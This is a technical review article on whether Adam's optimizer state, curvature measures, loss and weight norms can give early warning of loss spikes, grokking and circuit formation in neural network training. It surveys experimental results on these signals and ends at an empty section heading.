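# Optimizer state as an early warning signal for internal reorganization in neural networks

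## What optimizer state is and what it might warn of

Training a neural network means repeatedly making small corrections to its parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine what the network computes. The optimizer is the rule that turns each batch of training data into a correction. Most optimizers also keep an optimizer state, a set of numbers carried from one step to the next to make training faster and steadier. These are typically running averages of recent gradients.

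A few researchers have started to ask whether optimizer state could also warn of the abrupt changes that networks sometimes undergo in the middle of training. Accuracy on unseen problems can stay near chance for thousands of steps and then climb to perfect, or a language model can quickly learn to copy patterns from earlier in its input. If optimizer state, or some other measurement of gradients and curvature that takes little compute, shifted before such a change, developers would have time to pause the run or look more closely.

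### From gradient descent to Adam

Training starts from a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The gradient g lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter θ. Gradient descent moves every parameter a little way downhill:

```
θ ← θ − η·g
```

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Computing g over a whole dataset takes a lot of computation, so each step normally uses a minibatch, a small random sample of the examples. The minibatch gradient is the true gradient plus sampling noise, and that noise is a large part of why optimizer state is hard to interpret.

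Momentum and weight decay are nearly universal additions to gradient descent. Momentum replaces the latest gradient with a running average of recent ones, so steps in a consistent direction add up and back-and-forth steps cancel. Weight decay shrinks every parameter towards zero by a small fraction at each step, so a weight stays large only if the gradient keeps rebuilding it.

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, combined momentum with a separate step size for every parameter. Their optimizer stores two numbers per parameter, a first moment m and a second moment v, and at step t it does the following:

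```
m ← β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g
v ← β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²
m̂ = m / (1 − β₁ᵗ)
v̂ = v / (1 − β₂ᵗ)
θ ← θ − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)
```

So m averages recent gradients and v averages their squares. The constants β₁ and β₂ set how far back the averages reach. At the usual values of 0.9 and 0.999, m reaches back roughly ten steps and v roughly a thousand. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small early on, and the two middle lines correct this. The constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero.

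The ratio m̂/√v̂, which Kingma and Ba call a signal-to-noise ratio, determines how far each parameter moves relative to η. If a parameter's gradient has kept the same value for a long time, the ratio is 1 or −1 and the parameter moves by the full η. If the gradient keeps flipping sign, m̂ stays near zero while √v̂ does not, so the parameter hardly moves. Multiplying every gradient by ten doesn't change the ratio, because the factor cancels.

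Adam remains the default optimizer for large language models (Zhang, 2026, *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers*), and most current work uses a variant called AdamW. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) pointed out that when the weight decay term is added to the gradient, Adam divides it by √v̂ too, so weights with a history of large gradients decay less than they should. AdamW subtracts the decay from the weights separately. A typical decay strength for language models is 0.1, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), but many of the small experiments on delayed generalization use 1.

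Even ε can matter. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) followed small networks from step 20,000 to step 100,000 and found √v̂ below 10⁻⁸ for almost every parameter. At that point ε dominates the denominator, so v has almost no effect on the steps, and AdamW behaves like plain gradient descent with momentum and a learning rate of 10⁵.

### Curvature and the 2/η limit

The gradient gives the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes how quickly those slopes change as the parameters move. Each of its eigenvectors is a direction in parameter space, and the matching eigenvalue is the curvature along that direction. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness.

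Sharpness matters because it limits the learning rate. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, give the standard derivation on a one-dimensional quadratic, f(x) = ½ax² + bx + c, with a > 0. Its minimum is at x* = −b/a, and its gradient at x is ax + b, which equals a(x − x*). One step of gradient descent therefore gives

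```
x_new − x* = (1 − ηa)·(x − x*)
```

The distance from the minimum shrinks only if 1 − ηa lies between −1 and 1, that is, if a < 2/η. Above that limit, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side. On a surface with curvatures of 20 and 1, a learning rate of η = 0.09 puts the limit at about 22. Each step then multiplies the error in the steep direction by −0.8, so ten steps cut it to about a tenth. At η = 0.11 the limit drops to about 18, the factor becomes −1.2, and ten steps make the error about six times as large.

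Real loss surfaces are only locally quadratic, so training need not diverge when sharpness exceeds 2/η. When Cohen and colleagues trained a small image classifier on full-batch gradients at η = 0.01, sharpness rose steadily until it reached 2/η = 200. The parameters then began to oscillate, at first too weakly to affect the loss, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. The loss recovered and kept falling unevenly, while sharpness hovered at or just above 200 for the rest of training. Sharpness first crossed the limit before the first spike, but an alarm triggered by sharpness above 2/η would have stayed on almost permanently.

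For Adam, the relevant quantity is the preconditioned sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after Adam's rescaling of each parameter by √v. In *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) found that in full-batch training it settles near (2 + 2β₁)/((1 − β₁)η), or 38/η at β₁ = 0.9. The ordinary sharpness usually keeps rising, because v adapts and lets Adam move into regions of higher curvature. The stored state directly affects stability, because if v falls while the loss surface stays the same, the effective steps get longer and the preconditioned sharpness rises.

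### Three kinds of event

A loss spike, a sudden and usually temporary rise in training loss, is an event in the optimization and can happen without the network learning anything. Delayed generalization and the formation of a new circuit are changes in what the network computes. Evidence that a signal anticipates spikes is therefore only weak evidence that it anticipates either of these changes.

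The best-known example of delayed generalization is grokking, in which a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters on half of all the division problems modulo 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy, measured on the other half, improved very little before step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to catch up. That run used no weight decay and is an extreme case. In a related task, weight decay more than halved the training data the network needed, compared with most other changes they tried. Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, measure the delay as the number of steps between first reaching 100% training accuracy and first reaching 100% validation accuracy. In one of their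 examples, training accuracy reached 100% in under 300 steps and validation accuracy in about 7,000.

A circuit is a group of weights that together carry out an identifiable computation. The standard example in language models involves the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token (a word or piece of a word) and copies what followed it. If "Mrs Dursley" appeared earlier in a passage, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs". It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which writes into each position what came just before it. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found that these heads formed in models of many sizes between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text.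 The gain from context, measured as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats and then stayed there. One-layer models, which cannot form the two-layer circuit, showed no such jump.

They called this a phase change, by analogy with melting ice. The term covers any change in behaviour or internal structure that is fast compared with the training before and after it, so it includes grokking. The training loss jumps up in a spike, has long been near its floor when grokking happens, and falls faster than before while induction heads form. A signal that actually measures instability could therefore work well for spikes but be useless for grokking and the formation of induction heads.

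### Why there might be a warning

Optimizer state might give early warning because weights move slowly. Adam limits each parameter's change to roughly η per step, so at η = 0.001 a weight that has to change by 0.1 needs at least about a hundred steps. A new circuit involves many weights, often in several layers, and behaviour may not improve until the parts work together. The optimizer must therefore start moving the weights in the new direction before the effect is visible in the network's outputs. During that time, the gradients of these weights should become more consistent from step to step, and m̂/√v̂ should grow.

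Internal structure can change before behaviour does. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, examined public checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open language model. At 1 billion training tokens the model already had the previous-token head but could not copy repeated sequences; by 21 billion it could. Howe found this by inspecting attention heads, though, not the optimizer. Critical slowing down, known from physics and ecology, is another reason to hope for an early warning. As a system's stable state gives way, the system recovers more slowly from disturbances and fluctuates more. But a network that jumped between two states that both stayed stable would show neither sign.

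It is less clear whether the drift would be visible in the stored averages. Suppose one parameter's minibatch gradients scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and a forming circuit shifts their mean to 0.1. The second moment settles at the variance plus the squared mean, so it rises from 1 to 1.01. With Gaussian noise and β₂ = 0.999, it fluctuates randomly by about 3%, three times the change. The first moment moves from 0 to 0.1 but fluctuates by about 0.23, so neither shift would stand out from the noise.

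Across thousands of parameters with the same pull, the average of m² would rise by about a fifth, which a monitor should easily detect if it grouped the right parameters. Pooling would also reveal the 1% rise in v, but only if nothing else about the gradients changed by 1% in the meantime, which is unlikely in a training run. Small grokking experiments often avoid sampling noise. Notsawo and colleagues, for example, compute each gradient on the entire training set. Gradients in language model pretraining do have sampling noise, so a clean signal in v from a full-batch experiment may not appear there.

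### What the signals cost

The easiest candidates to monitor are m and v themselves, which are already in memory. Together they hold about twice as many numbers as the model has parameters, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, or 14 billion for a model with 7 billion parameters. Saving all of them at every step would be impractical, but keeping a running summary for each layer adds almost no overhead. However, these signals depend on the optimizer. Adam-mini, which Zhang presents as a replacement for Adam, halves the memory for optimizer state, mostly by giving up separate second moments for individual parameters. Other methods store the moments only in compressed form. A monitor that uses per-parameter v would have to be adapted to these methods.

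The loss, the gradient norm (the length of the gradient vector) and the weight norm (the length of the parameter vector) are by-products of training that can be logged with a line or two of code. They exist under any optimizer, but each reduces the whole network to one number, and a small circuit may not change that number much.

Other measurements need extra passes through the network, and Hessian eigenvalues need the most computation. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet et al., 2026) explains that the usual algorithms multiply the Hessian by a vector repeatedly, sometimes hundreds of times, and that fast attention code often lacks the second derivatives this requires. Most studies have therefore stayed near 10 million parameters. The paper proposes a substitute called critical sharpness, defined as 2/η_c, where η_c is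 the smallest learning rate at which the optimizer's next update would raise the loss. Searching for η_c takes five or six forward passes, and the paper applies the method to models of up to 7 billion parameters. Critical sharpness measures curvature along the update, whereas the largest Hessian eigenvalue measures it in the direction where it is greatest, so the two can differ.

Comparisons of gradient steps on different minibatches also fall into this class, since they use gradients that training would not otherwise compute. The gradient noise scale is the variance of per-example gradients divided by the squared length of the mean gradient. Measuring it can take almost no extra compute if the training code already keeps gradients from separate parts of a batch, but a fair amount if it doesn't.

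### Coinciding, preceding, predicting, causing

A signal may coincide with a change, precede it, predict when it will come, or cause it. Claims about early warning tend to conflate these four relationships, though each needs different evidence.

Olsson and colleagues were careful not to conclude from timing alone that induction heads cause the gain from context. The heads and the gain appear in the same window of training, but a third development, such as the network learning to pass information between layers at all, could have produced both. For their large models, they had only about 15 checkpoints with which to establish even the shared timing.

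Showing that a signal precedes an event is only somewhat stronger evidence that it can serve as a warning. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) recounts earlier experiments on modular arithmetic in which a measure of curvature began to rise 600 to 1,600 steps before generalization. An analyst who knows when the event happened can always search backwards from it for a rise. To interpret a rise during a live run, an observer needs to know how often such rises occur without the event following.

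Prediction therefore needs a rule fixed in advance and a count of its failures. Howe lets a rule raise one alarm per run and scores it on lead time (the steps between alarm and event), misses, and false alarms in runs where the event never happens. Two rules with the same rank correlation can have very different lead times. Across 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seed, an alarm based on the previous-token head and one based on the training loss ranked the runs from earliest to latest equally well, with a rank correlation of 0.977 for both. The median lead was 975 steps for the head but 50 for the loss, so the loss rule was detecting the event as it happened. Notsawo and colleagues use oscillations in the early loss to judge whether a run will generalize at all, which is useful for deciding what to train but doesn't predict when generalization will happen.

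Only an intervention can establish cause. In the experiments that Xu describes, suppressing the part of the gradient that pointed away from the network's main path of travel prevented grokking, but boosting curvature did not speed it up. Curvature there seems to be a sign of grokking rather than a cause, though it could still serve as a warning. *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (Truong, 2026) comes closest to testing optimizer state itself. In that study, one half-trained network received the direction of another's weight vector and then continued training. The final circuit resembled the donor's, whether Truong reset Adam's moments or transplanted them between the networks. At least in those runs, the weights mattered more than the moments for which circuit formed, though the moments could still carry information about when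 it formed.

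## Adam's second moment before loss spikes

Optimizer state has worked best as an early warning for loss spikes, because Adam's second moment v helps cause many of them. Adam divides each step by √v, so the step is too large when v is much smaller than the current squared gradients.

### How v goes out of date

The problem starts when part of a network has little left to learn and its gradients shrink. The term (1 − β₂)·g² then adds almost nothing to v, so v is multiplied by about β₂ at every step. It halves roughly every 690 steps at β₂ = 0.999 and every 14 steps at β₂ = 0.95. When large gradients return, v rises just as slowly.

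Suppose one parameter's gradient has been steady at 1, so that m and v are both 1, and then jumps to 10 and stays there. After one step at β₂ = 0.999, v is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 100 = 1.099, and the gradient is about 9.5 times √v. At β₂ = 0.95, v is 5.95 and the ratio is about 4.1. The update uses m rather than the current gradient, and at β₁ = 0.9, m takes about ten steps to catch up with the new gradient.

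| Large gradients so far | g/√v, β₂ = 0.999 | m/√v, β₂ = 0.999 | g/√v, β₂ = 0.95 | m/√v, β₂ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 8.2 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

All of these ratios were 1 before the jump. With β₂ = 0.999, the parameter eventually moves five times as fast as before, while with β₂ = 0.95 it hardly speeds up. The ratio g/√v also peaks immediately, well before the steps reach their full size, so monitoring it gives a little advance warning. Since v includes (1 − β₂)·g², g/√v cannot exceed 1/√(1 − β₂), which is about 32 at β₂ = 0.999 and 4.5 at β₂ = 0.95.

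### RMS spikes in image-text models

The first careful count came from Wortsman, Dettmers and colleagues (2023), in *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models*. They trained CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, for 20,000 steps each. The largest had about a billion parameters. For a given layer they computed a quantity that the designers of Adafactor, an earlier optimizer, had introduced:

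```
RMS = √( mean of g²/v over the layer's parameters )
```

RMS stays near 1 while v is up to date and rises well above 1 when v lags. Wortsman and colleagues counted an RMS spike whenever RMS reached 2.3 in the patch embedding layer, the first layer of the image network, which turns small squares of the image into vectors. They counted a loss spike when several losses within ten steps exceeded the running mean by 3.2 running standard deviations. They reported that 28 of 30 loss spikes came 1 to 8 steps after an RMS spike, though their appendix gives 14 of 15 for the largest model and 13 of 15 for the next size down, a total of 27. They estimated about a 1% probability that a loss spike would fall in that window by chance.

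The rule missed very few loss spikes, but it raised many false alarms. The largest model's runs contained 76 RMS spikes and only 15 loss spikes, so about four in five alarms were false. Wortsman and colleagues also chose both thresholds using the same loss curves they scored the rule on, and they report no results on new runs. The choice of layer also mattered. When they computed RMS for an attention layer in the middle of the network, none of the loss spikes followed an RMS spike.

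Eight steps is too little time for a person to react, but an optimizer can adjust automatically. Wortsman and colleagues built a variant of AdamW that divides a layer's learning rate by its RMS whenever the RMS exceeds 1. It removed the spikes in the largest model and gave better accuracy than gradient clipping, the usual practice of shortening any gradient that exceeds a fixed length. False alarms do little harm here because each one only shortens a few steps, though they would be a serious problem if every alarm paused the run.

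Lowering β₂ also prevented the spikes and kept RMS close to 1, so the warning disappeared too. Setting β₂ too low, however, slowed training.

### Curvature in the direction of the gradient

A lagging v explains why a few steps are too long, but not why the loss shoots up. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) address this in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* using the one-parameter loss ½θ². Its curvature is 1 everywhere, and gradient descent with a small learning rate converges smoothly. With Adam, the loss first fell steadily, then jumped each time η/√v reached about 38. That is the limit that Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues found for β₁ = 0.9 in full-batch training.

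In one run with β₂ = 0.99, the parameter crossed the limit at step 782 and its gradients began to grow. They were still so small that v kept falling until step 845. By then, √v had dropped by roughly another quarter and the instability had worsened, but the gradients were finally large enough to push v back up and end the spike. With β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.5, v adjusted quickly enough to track the gradients, and the loss only oscillated.

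In a real network, the preconditioned sharpness can pass its limit while the loss keeps falling, because the gradient may have almost no component in the unstable direction. Bai and colleagues therefore measure the curvature along the gradient:

```
λ_grad = gᵀĤg / ‖g‖²
```

Here Ĥ is the Hessian after Adam's rescaling, with an extra factor for momentum that brings the limit back to 2/η. In the simpler case of plain gradient descent, one step changes the loss by about −η‖g‖² + ½η²·gᵀHg, which is positive exactly when the curvature along the gradient exceeds 2/η. Computing λ_grad takes one Hessian-vector product, while computing the largest eigenvalue takes perhaps five to ten.

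The same derivation shows why λ_grad gives so little notice, since crossing the limit means that the *next* step will raise the loss. In a small network that Bai and colleagues trained to fit a 50-dimensional function, the largest eigenvalue crossed 2/η at step 179, and λ_grad crossed it at step 184, just as the spike began. In another small network, the largest eigenvalue exceeded the limit ten times, for seven spikes, while λ_grad was above it whenever a spike occurred. The largest eigenvalue therefore gave about five steps' warning but raised some false alarms, while λ_grad was more accurate but gave almost no warning. Curvature along Adam's actual update crossed the limit only after the loss had started to rise. That is discouraging for critical sharpness, the less compute-intensive substitute that Kalra and colleagues proposed, because it is also measured along the update.

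Bai and colleagues next tested an 8-layer transformer with about 10 million parameters as it learned a synthetic reasoning task from random minibatches. The loss spiked seven times. Before each spike, v in the embeddings and in part of the attention layers decayed by a factor of 0.999003 per step, almost exactly β₂. Minibatch noise also made λ_grad jump above 2/η at other times, so they replaced each value with the lowest of the previous, current and next steps. This "sustained" version matched all seven spikes with no false alarms, but each value is only available one step later, so it works better for diagnosis than for forecasting.

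The paper also reports on a language model with 187 million parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. Its loss spiked several times at β₂ = 0.999 and less often at lower values. The paper examines one of these spikes closely, between steps 14,250 and 14,400. Gradients in some layers shrank beforehand, and λ_grad then exceeded the limit. This is good evidence that the mechanism occurs in language model pretraining, but one spike is not enough to estimate the rate of misses or false alarms.

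The long decay of v comes first, so it would give earlier warning than either curvature measure. A monitor could detect it by dividing each layer's v by its previous value. Bai and colleagues don't report how often v decays like this without a spike.

### Other routes to a spike

Spikes also occur in runs where v adapts quickly. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023) studied language models with 7, 30, 65 and 546 billion parameters, all trained at β₂ = 0.95. Spikes were prominent in the largest model, moderate in the 65-billion model and absent in the two smaller ones.

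Their explanation starts in the early layers, where gradients became so small that √v fell below ε (10⁻⁸) and updates practically stopped. Because the weights barely moved and the batches were very large, each gradient was nearly the same as the one before. The values of m/√v in such a layer, which normally form a bell curve around zero, split into two clusters near 1 and −1. This is harmless as long as ε dominates the update's denominator. But an unusual batch can lift the gradients above ε, and then nearly every parameter in the layer takes a full-sized step at once. In a network with billions of parameters, the combined step is only weakly related to the direction of steepest descent. It produces larger gradients, which produce more such steps.

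Molybog et al. and Bai et al. both describe gradients fading in some layers, v decaying, and the gradients then returning. They disagree about why the steps taken when the gradients return are harmful. Bai et al. argue that the steps are too long for the curvature, while Molybog et al. argue that too many parameters move in lockstep. The evidence for lockstep consists of snapshots from four runs, with no experiment that creates or removes the clusters to test whether spikes follow.

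The two clusters seem to show that a network is vulnerable to loss spikes more than that a spike is about to happen. Molybog and colleagues found them only in the two models that spiked, and in more layers as training went on, but the clusters could form and dissolve without a spike. The gradient norm of the early layers gave a better indication of timing because it rose one step before the loss, though not every such rise led to a spike.

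Tang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Quadratic Loss*, suggest one reason why β₂ = 0.95 may not be low enough. They varied β₁ and β₂ in six small settings, including transformers for modular arithmetic and image classifiers. The loss spiked repeatedly when v's averaging period was too long relative to m's, and the boundary was close to a straight line, 1 − β₂ = C·(1 − β₁). For a transformer that learned modular division, their fit puts the boundary at β₂ ≈ 0.73 when β₁ = 0.9. These values come from small networks whose predictions on the training data had become very confident, with one random seed per setting, so they don't carry over to language model pretraining.

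The proposed explanation for the straight line is that the loss around a confident network is quadratic only very close to its minimum. Farther out, it rises much more steeply. In the modular division case, it rose with roughly the eleventh power of the distance, and the quadratic region was about as wide as one optimizer step. The Hessian describes only that region, so it understates how steep the loss becomes within one step, which matters for any monitor that uses it.

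Tang and colleagues also describe a one-parameter model in which v decays at the rate β₂ but no spike follows, because the curvature falls even faster. A monitor that relied on the decay of v alone would therefore, at least in principle, raise false alarms.

*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram et al., 2026) describes a much slower failure, again at β₂ = 0.95. In its experiments, some language models looked healthy for most of a long run before the loss rose and never recovered. The division by √v contributes here too, by letting the logits, the scores that the output layer gives to every possible next token, drift up or down together. This shared shift would have no effect in exact arithmetic, because the model's predictions depend only on the differences between logits, but in 16-bit arithmetic large logits leave fewer digits for those differences.

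The rounding error in the output layer grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. The logits also grew in a run that computed this layer in 32-bit arithmetic, but that run stayed stable. An alarm based on logit size would have gone off falsely in that run, unlike one based on rounding error. RMS, which compares g² with v, measures neither logit size nor rounding error.

### A precursor that failed under Adam

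Ghosh (2026), in *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics*, looked for an earlier signal using tools from fluid mechanics. Near the current weights, a training step roughly multiplies a small disturbance by a matrix. The disturbance eventually dies out if the matrix's spectral radius (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) is below 1, and grows if it is above 1. If the matrix is non-normal (its eigenvectors are not perpendicular), a disturbance can grow many times over before it dies out. Ghosh proposed the eigenvector condition number κ as a warning because it puts an upper limit on this temporary growth.

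The test used a network with 241 parameters and an artificial regression task. Training converged under Adam, with the loss below 0.01 by step 50, even though the spectral radius rose steadily from about 1 to about 33 over 600 steps, which should indicate severe instability. κ had isolated peaks, including one near step 400, but showed no systematic pattern before the early loss spikes.

Ghosh attributes the failure to the assumption that v stays fixed, which breaks down when v changes quickly. Momentum may also have contributed, since the matrix leaves out Adam's first moment. A spectral radius of 33 corresponds to a preconditioned sharpness of about 34/η if the dominant curvature is positive. That is far above the stability limit of 2/η for training without momentum, but below the limit of 38/η for β₁ = 0.9. On this reading, the matrix indicated instability even though the real optimizer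 was stable.

The results were better under gradient descent with momentum. Ghosh set the learning rate well above the stable range, and the loss spiked nine times in the first hundred steps. κ was roughly ten times higher during that period than afterwards. But it gave no warning of the first two spikes and only 10 to 45 steps' warning of later ones, while plain sharpness gave 23 to 85 steps. The sharpness lead times are all measured from a single threshold crossing around step 10, so sharpness in effect gave one warning for the whole unstable period rather than predicting each spike.

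### How large runs handle spikes

Teams that train large models mostly deal with spikes after they happen. Molybog and colleagues recount that when Google trained its PaLM language model, the team restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches. The spike did not return, even when the team later fed the skipped batches to the model, so the data alone could not have caused it. *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models* (2026) likewise shows spikes at different steps in two runs whose ordinary fluctuations match. Molybog and colleagues argue that skipping works because a spike needs both an unusual batch and a vulnerable optimizer state.

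If so, skipping the batch leaves the vulnerable state in place. In small models with frequent, short-lived spikes, Chen and colleagues found that skipping the triggering batches and restoring an earlier optimizer state only postponed the next spike. Hiding the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss removed the visible spikes but made the model learn less well. Giving the normalization layers a learnable scale, which many current language models have, helped far more and suppressed most of these spikes.

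Many spikes need no response. In the 546-billion-parameter run, the loss usually recovered within about a dozen steps. The team behind the language model *K2-V2* (2025) flagged a spike whenever the loss was far above its recent median, and found most spikes in the first 40% of training. It rolled the model back only for wide spikes it judged malignant.

The main way to prevent loss spikes is to lower β₂. Bai and colleagues note that many recent large language models use 0.95 or less. A lower β₂ makes the RMS warning less useful, since it worked best in CLIP runs where v updated more slowly. At β₂ = 0.95, RMS cannot exceed 4.5 however large the jump in the gradient, and some of the remaining spikes, such as the slow failures in the output layer, have causes that RMS doesn't measure.

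### Reorganization or numerical fault

Adam produces loss spikes even on the loss ½θ², where there is nothing to reorganize. The slow failures that Chen and colleagues studied come from rounding.

Still, a spike can move a network a long way, sometimes to a better solution. Bai and colleagues trained transformers on 1,800 short sequences and tested them on 200 others. After some spikes, both training and test loss resumed falling. After what they called benign spikes, the test loss dropped quickly in a network that had been overfitting. After malignant spikes, the test loss stopped improving, and after catastrophic ones, neither loss recovered. In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) traced the recurring "slingshot" spikes of small networks to rounding in the loss calculation, yet in modular division each spike coincided with a step up in test accuracy. So a numerical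 fault and a real change in what the network computes can occur together in one spike.

These experiments track loss and accuracy, so they don't show whether a benign spike builds a new circuit or shifts the balance between existing ones. Molybog and colleagues suspect that early layers change more when the loss fails to recover, but they did not test this. The warning signals cannot distinguish benign spikes from harmful ones. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, λ_grad exceeded 2/η in all four kinds of spike, so rolling back at every warning would undo the improvements along with the damage.

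## Weight norms and loss oscillations before grokking

The loss and the weight norm take the least compute to log of any training signals. Some loss spikes coincide with a jump in test accuracy, so several groups have looked for warnings of grokking in these two signals. Their work covers predicting both loss spikes and grokking itself, and nearly all of it uses small networks that learn modular arithmetic.

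### The slingshot cycle

Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, trained a two-layer transformer with about 450,000 parameters on modular division, using Adam without weight decay. The network fitted its training data by about step 300, but validation accuracy began to improve only after step 100,000. In the meantime, training followed a repeating cycle. The norm of the last layer's weights grew quickly while the training loss stayed near zero and the features entering that layer hardly changed. Then the loss spiked, the norm levelled off and the features changed rapidly. Validation accuracy often jumped at this point. The norm later started growing again.

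They called each full cycle a slingshot. Similar cycles appeared in image classifiers and even in linear networks trained with Adam, AdamW and RMSProp (an older optimizer that also divides by a running average of squared gradients). Ordinary gradient descent did not produce them.

In the modular division runs, the networks that grokked were the ones that went through slingshots. When Thilak and colleagues raised Adam's ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵, the slingshots disappeared, and the network had still not generalized after 500,000 steps. But a larger ε also shortens every step once the gradients are tiny. For a steady gradient of 10⁻⁹, Adam's step is about 0.09η at the smaller ε and 0.0001η at the larger one. The network may therefore have failed to generalize because its weights were barely changing, rather than because it lacked slingshots.

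Later work traced the spikes to rounding. A network's confidence in the right answer depends on the margin, which is how far the correct logit exceeds the others combined. At a margin of 17, the wrong answers together have a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁸. Standard code adds a number of this size to 1, and in 32-bit arithmetic the sum rounds to exactly 1. The gradient on the correct logit then becomes zero, while the gradients on the wrong logits stay slightly positive.

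These gradients should cancel out across the logits but no longer do. Liu and colleagues show that the imbalance pushes all the output weights in one direction, opposite to the average feature vector. This pushes the features the other way, and the two grow exponentially together. Eventually the margin of a few examples drops back below the rounding threshold and their gradients become nonzero again. Adam's v has decayed in the meantime, so the update is about 40 times its previous size and the loss spikes. Computing just the loss in 64-bit arithmetic was enough to remove the spikes. On this account, growth of the last-layer norm is a real precursor of a slingshot, because the same imbalance drives both.

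Slingshots are a poor precursor of grokking. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) rewrites the loss calculation so that a small term is never lost, which removes slingshots without changing the optimizer's ε. On addition modulo 31 with weight decay, all five runs grokked faster with the corrected loss, and average test accuracy was 100%, compared with 94% for the standard loss. On a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay, a single spike in the standard run cut test accuracy from 61% to 23%, while the corrected run climbed smoothly to 85%.

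Barron and colleagues suggest that whether spikes help depends on what else controls the weight norm, which could explain why they seemed to help in the original experiments. In a network that normalizes its features before the output layer, enlarging the earlier weights leaves the logits unchanged but makes each later step smaller relative to the weights. Without weight decay, a spike that inflates those weights would therefore act like an unplanned cut in the learning rate. Weight decay controls the norm more directly, and Thilak and colleagues themselves found that it gave comparable generalization much sooner, with no clear slingshots.

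Slingshots are also less likely outside small, nearly noiseless tasks, because a visible spike requires almost all examples to pass the rounding threshold together. When Liu and colleagues trained an image classifier on minibatches of 256, only about half the examples had passed the threshold after a million steps, and the norms grew without a loss spike. In a language model with 110 million parameters, about 4,000 of the 130,000 tokens in each step had a loss of exactly zero. Its logits also grew, but they grew more when the loss was computed in 64-bit arithmetic, reaching an average of 498 instead of 183 after 100,000 steps. The likely cause of this growth is the uneven frequency of words, so a growing norm in a language model is not evidence of a coming slingshot.

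### Warning of the next slingshot

In *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026) tested spike warnings on small transformers. They trained the models on addition modulo 97 for 8,000 updates, without weight decay, in four configurations that varied the learning rate, β₂ and the amount of training data. They chose the warning rules and thresholds using four runs of each configuration, then tested them on four new runs of each.

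A spike began when the average log loss over the next ten updates rose far enough above the median of the previous 200. The rise had to be at least tenfold, and larger still if the loss had been fluctuating widely. A warning counted as correct if it came within the 500 updates before the spike. The test ignored the 500 updates after each spike, when the network was still recovering.

The main signal estimates the dimension of the recent loss curve. It treats every stretch of 20 consecutive log losses as a point in 20-dimensional space, then measures how quickly the number of neighbouring points grows with distance. Doubling the distance roughly doubles the number of neighbours if the points lie along a curve, and quadruples it if they lie on a surface. A low estimate over a window of 500 updates triggers the alarm.

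The simpler alternative is roughness, the standard deviation of the step-to-step changes in log loss divided by the standard deviation of log loss. It also triggers an alarm when it is low, which means the loss is drifting smoothly instead of jittering.

The dimension estimate caught 22 of the 23 spikes in the test runs, and roughness caught all 23. Each raised 2.44 false alarms per 10,000 scored updates, or about one every 4,100 updates, a rate that would add up in a long run. Karlov and Kravatskiy applied the same procedure to 19 other signals, including these:

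| Signal | Log it uses | Spikes caught (of 23) | False alarms per 10,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between successive fluctuations | Weight norm | 23 | 2.34 |
| Lowest value since the last check | Loss | 23 | 2.34 |
| Roughness | Loss | 23 | 2.44 |
| Dimension estimate | Loss | 22 | 2.44 |
| Lowest value since the last check | Gradient norm | 22 | 2.34 |
| Lowest value since the last check | Weight norm | 14 | 3.40 |
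| Largest attention score | Attention layers | 4 | 1.70 |

With 23 events, a difference of one spike means very little. The lowest recent loss, which requires no analysis, did as well as any other signal. This is unsurprising under the rounding account, because a slingshot can begin only once the loss on most examples is almost zero. The raw weight norm did much worse than the correlation between its successive fluctuations, so how the norm changes seems to be more informative than its size.

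The thresholds worked reasonably well on a second set of runs. Karlov and Kravatskiy had set a limit of two false alarms per 10,000 updates on the first set, and most rules slightly exceeded it on the second. But the new runs used the same task and the same four configurations. The events were loss spikes, so the test did not measure whether any of these warnings predicted generalization.

### Oscillations in the first few hundred steps

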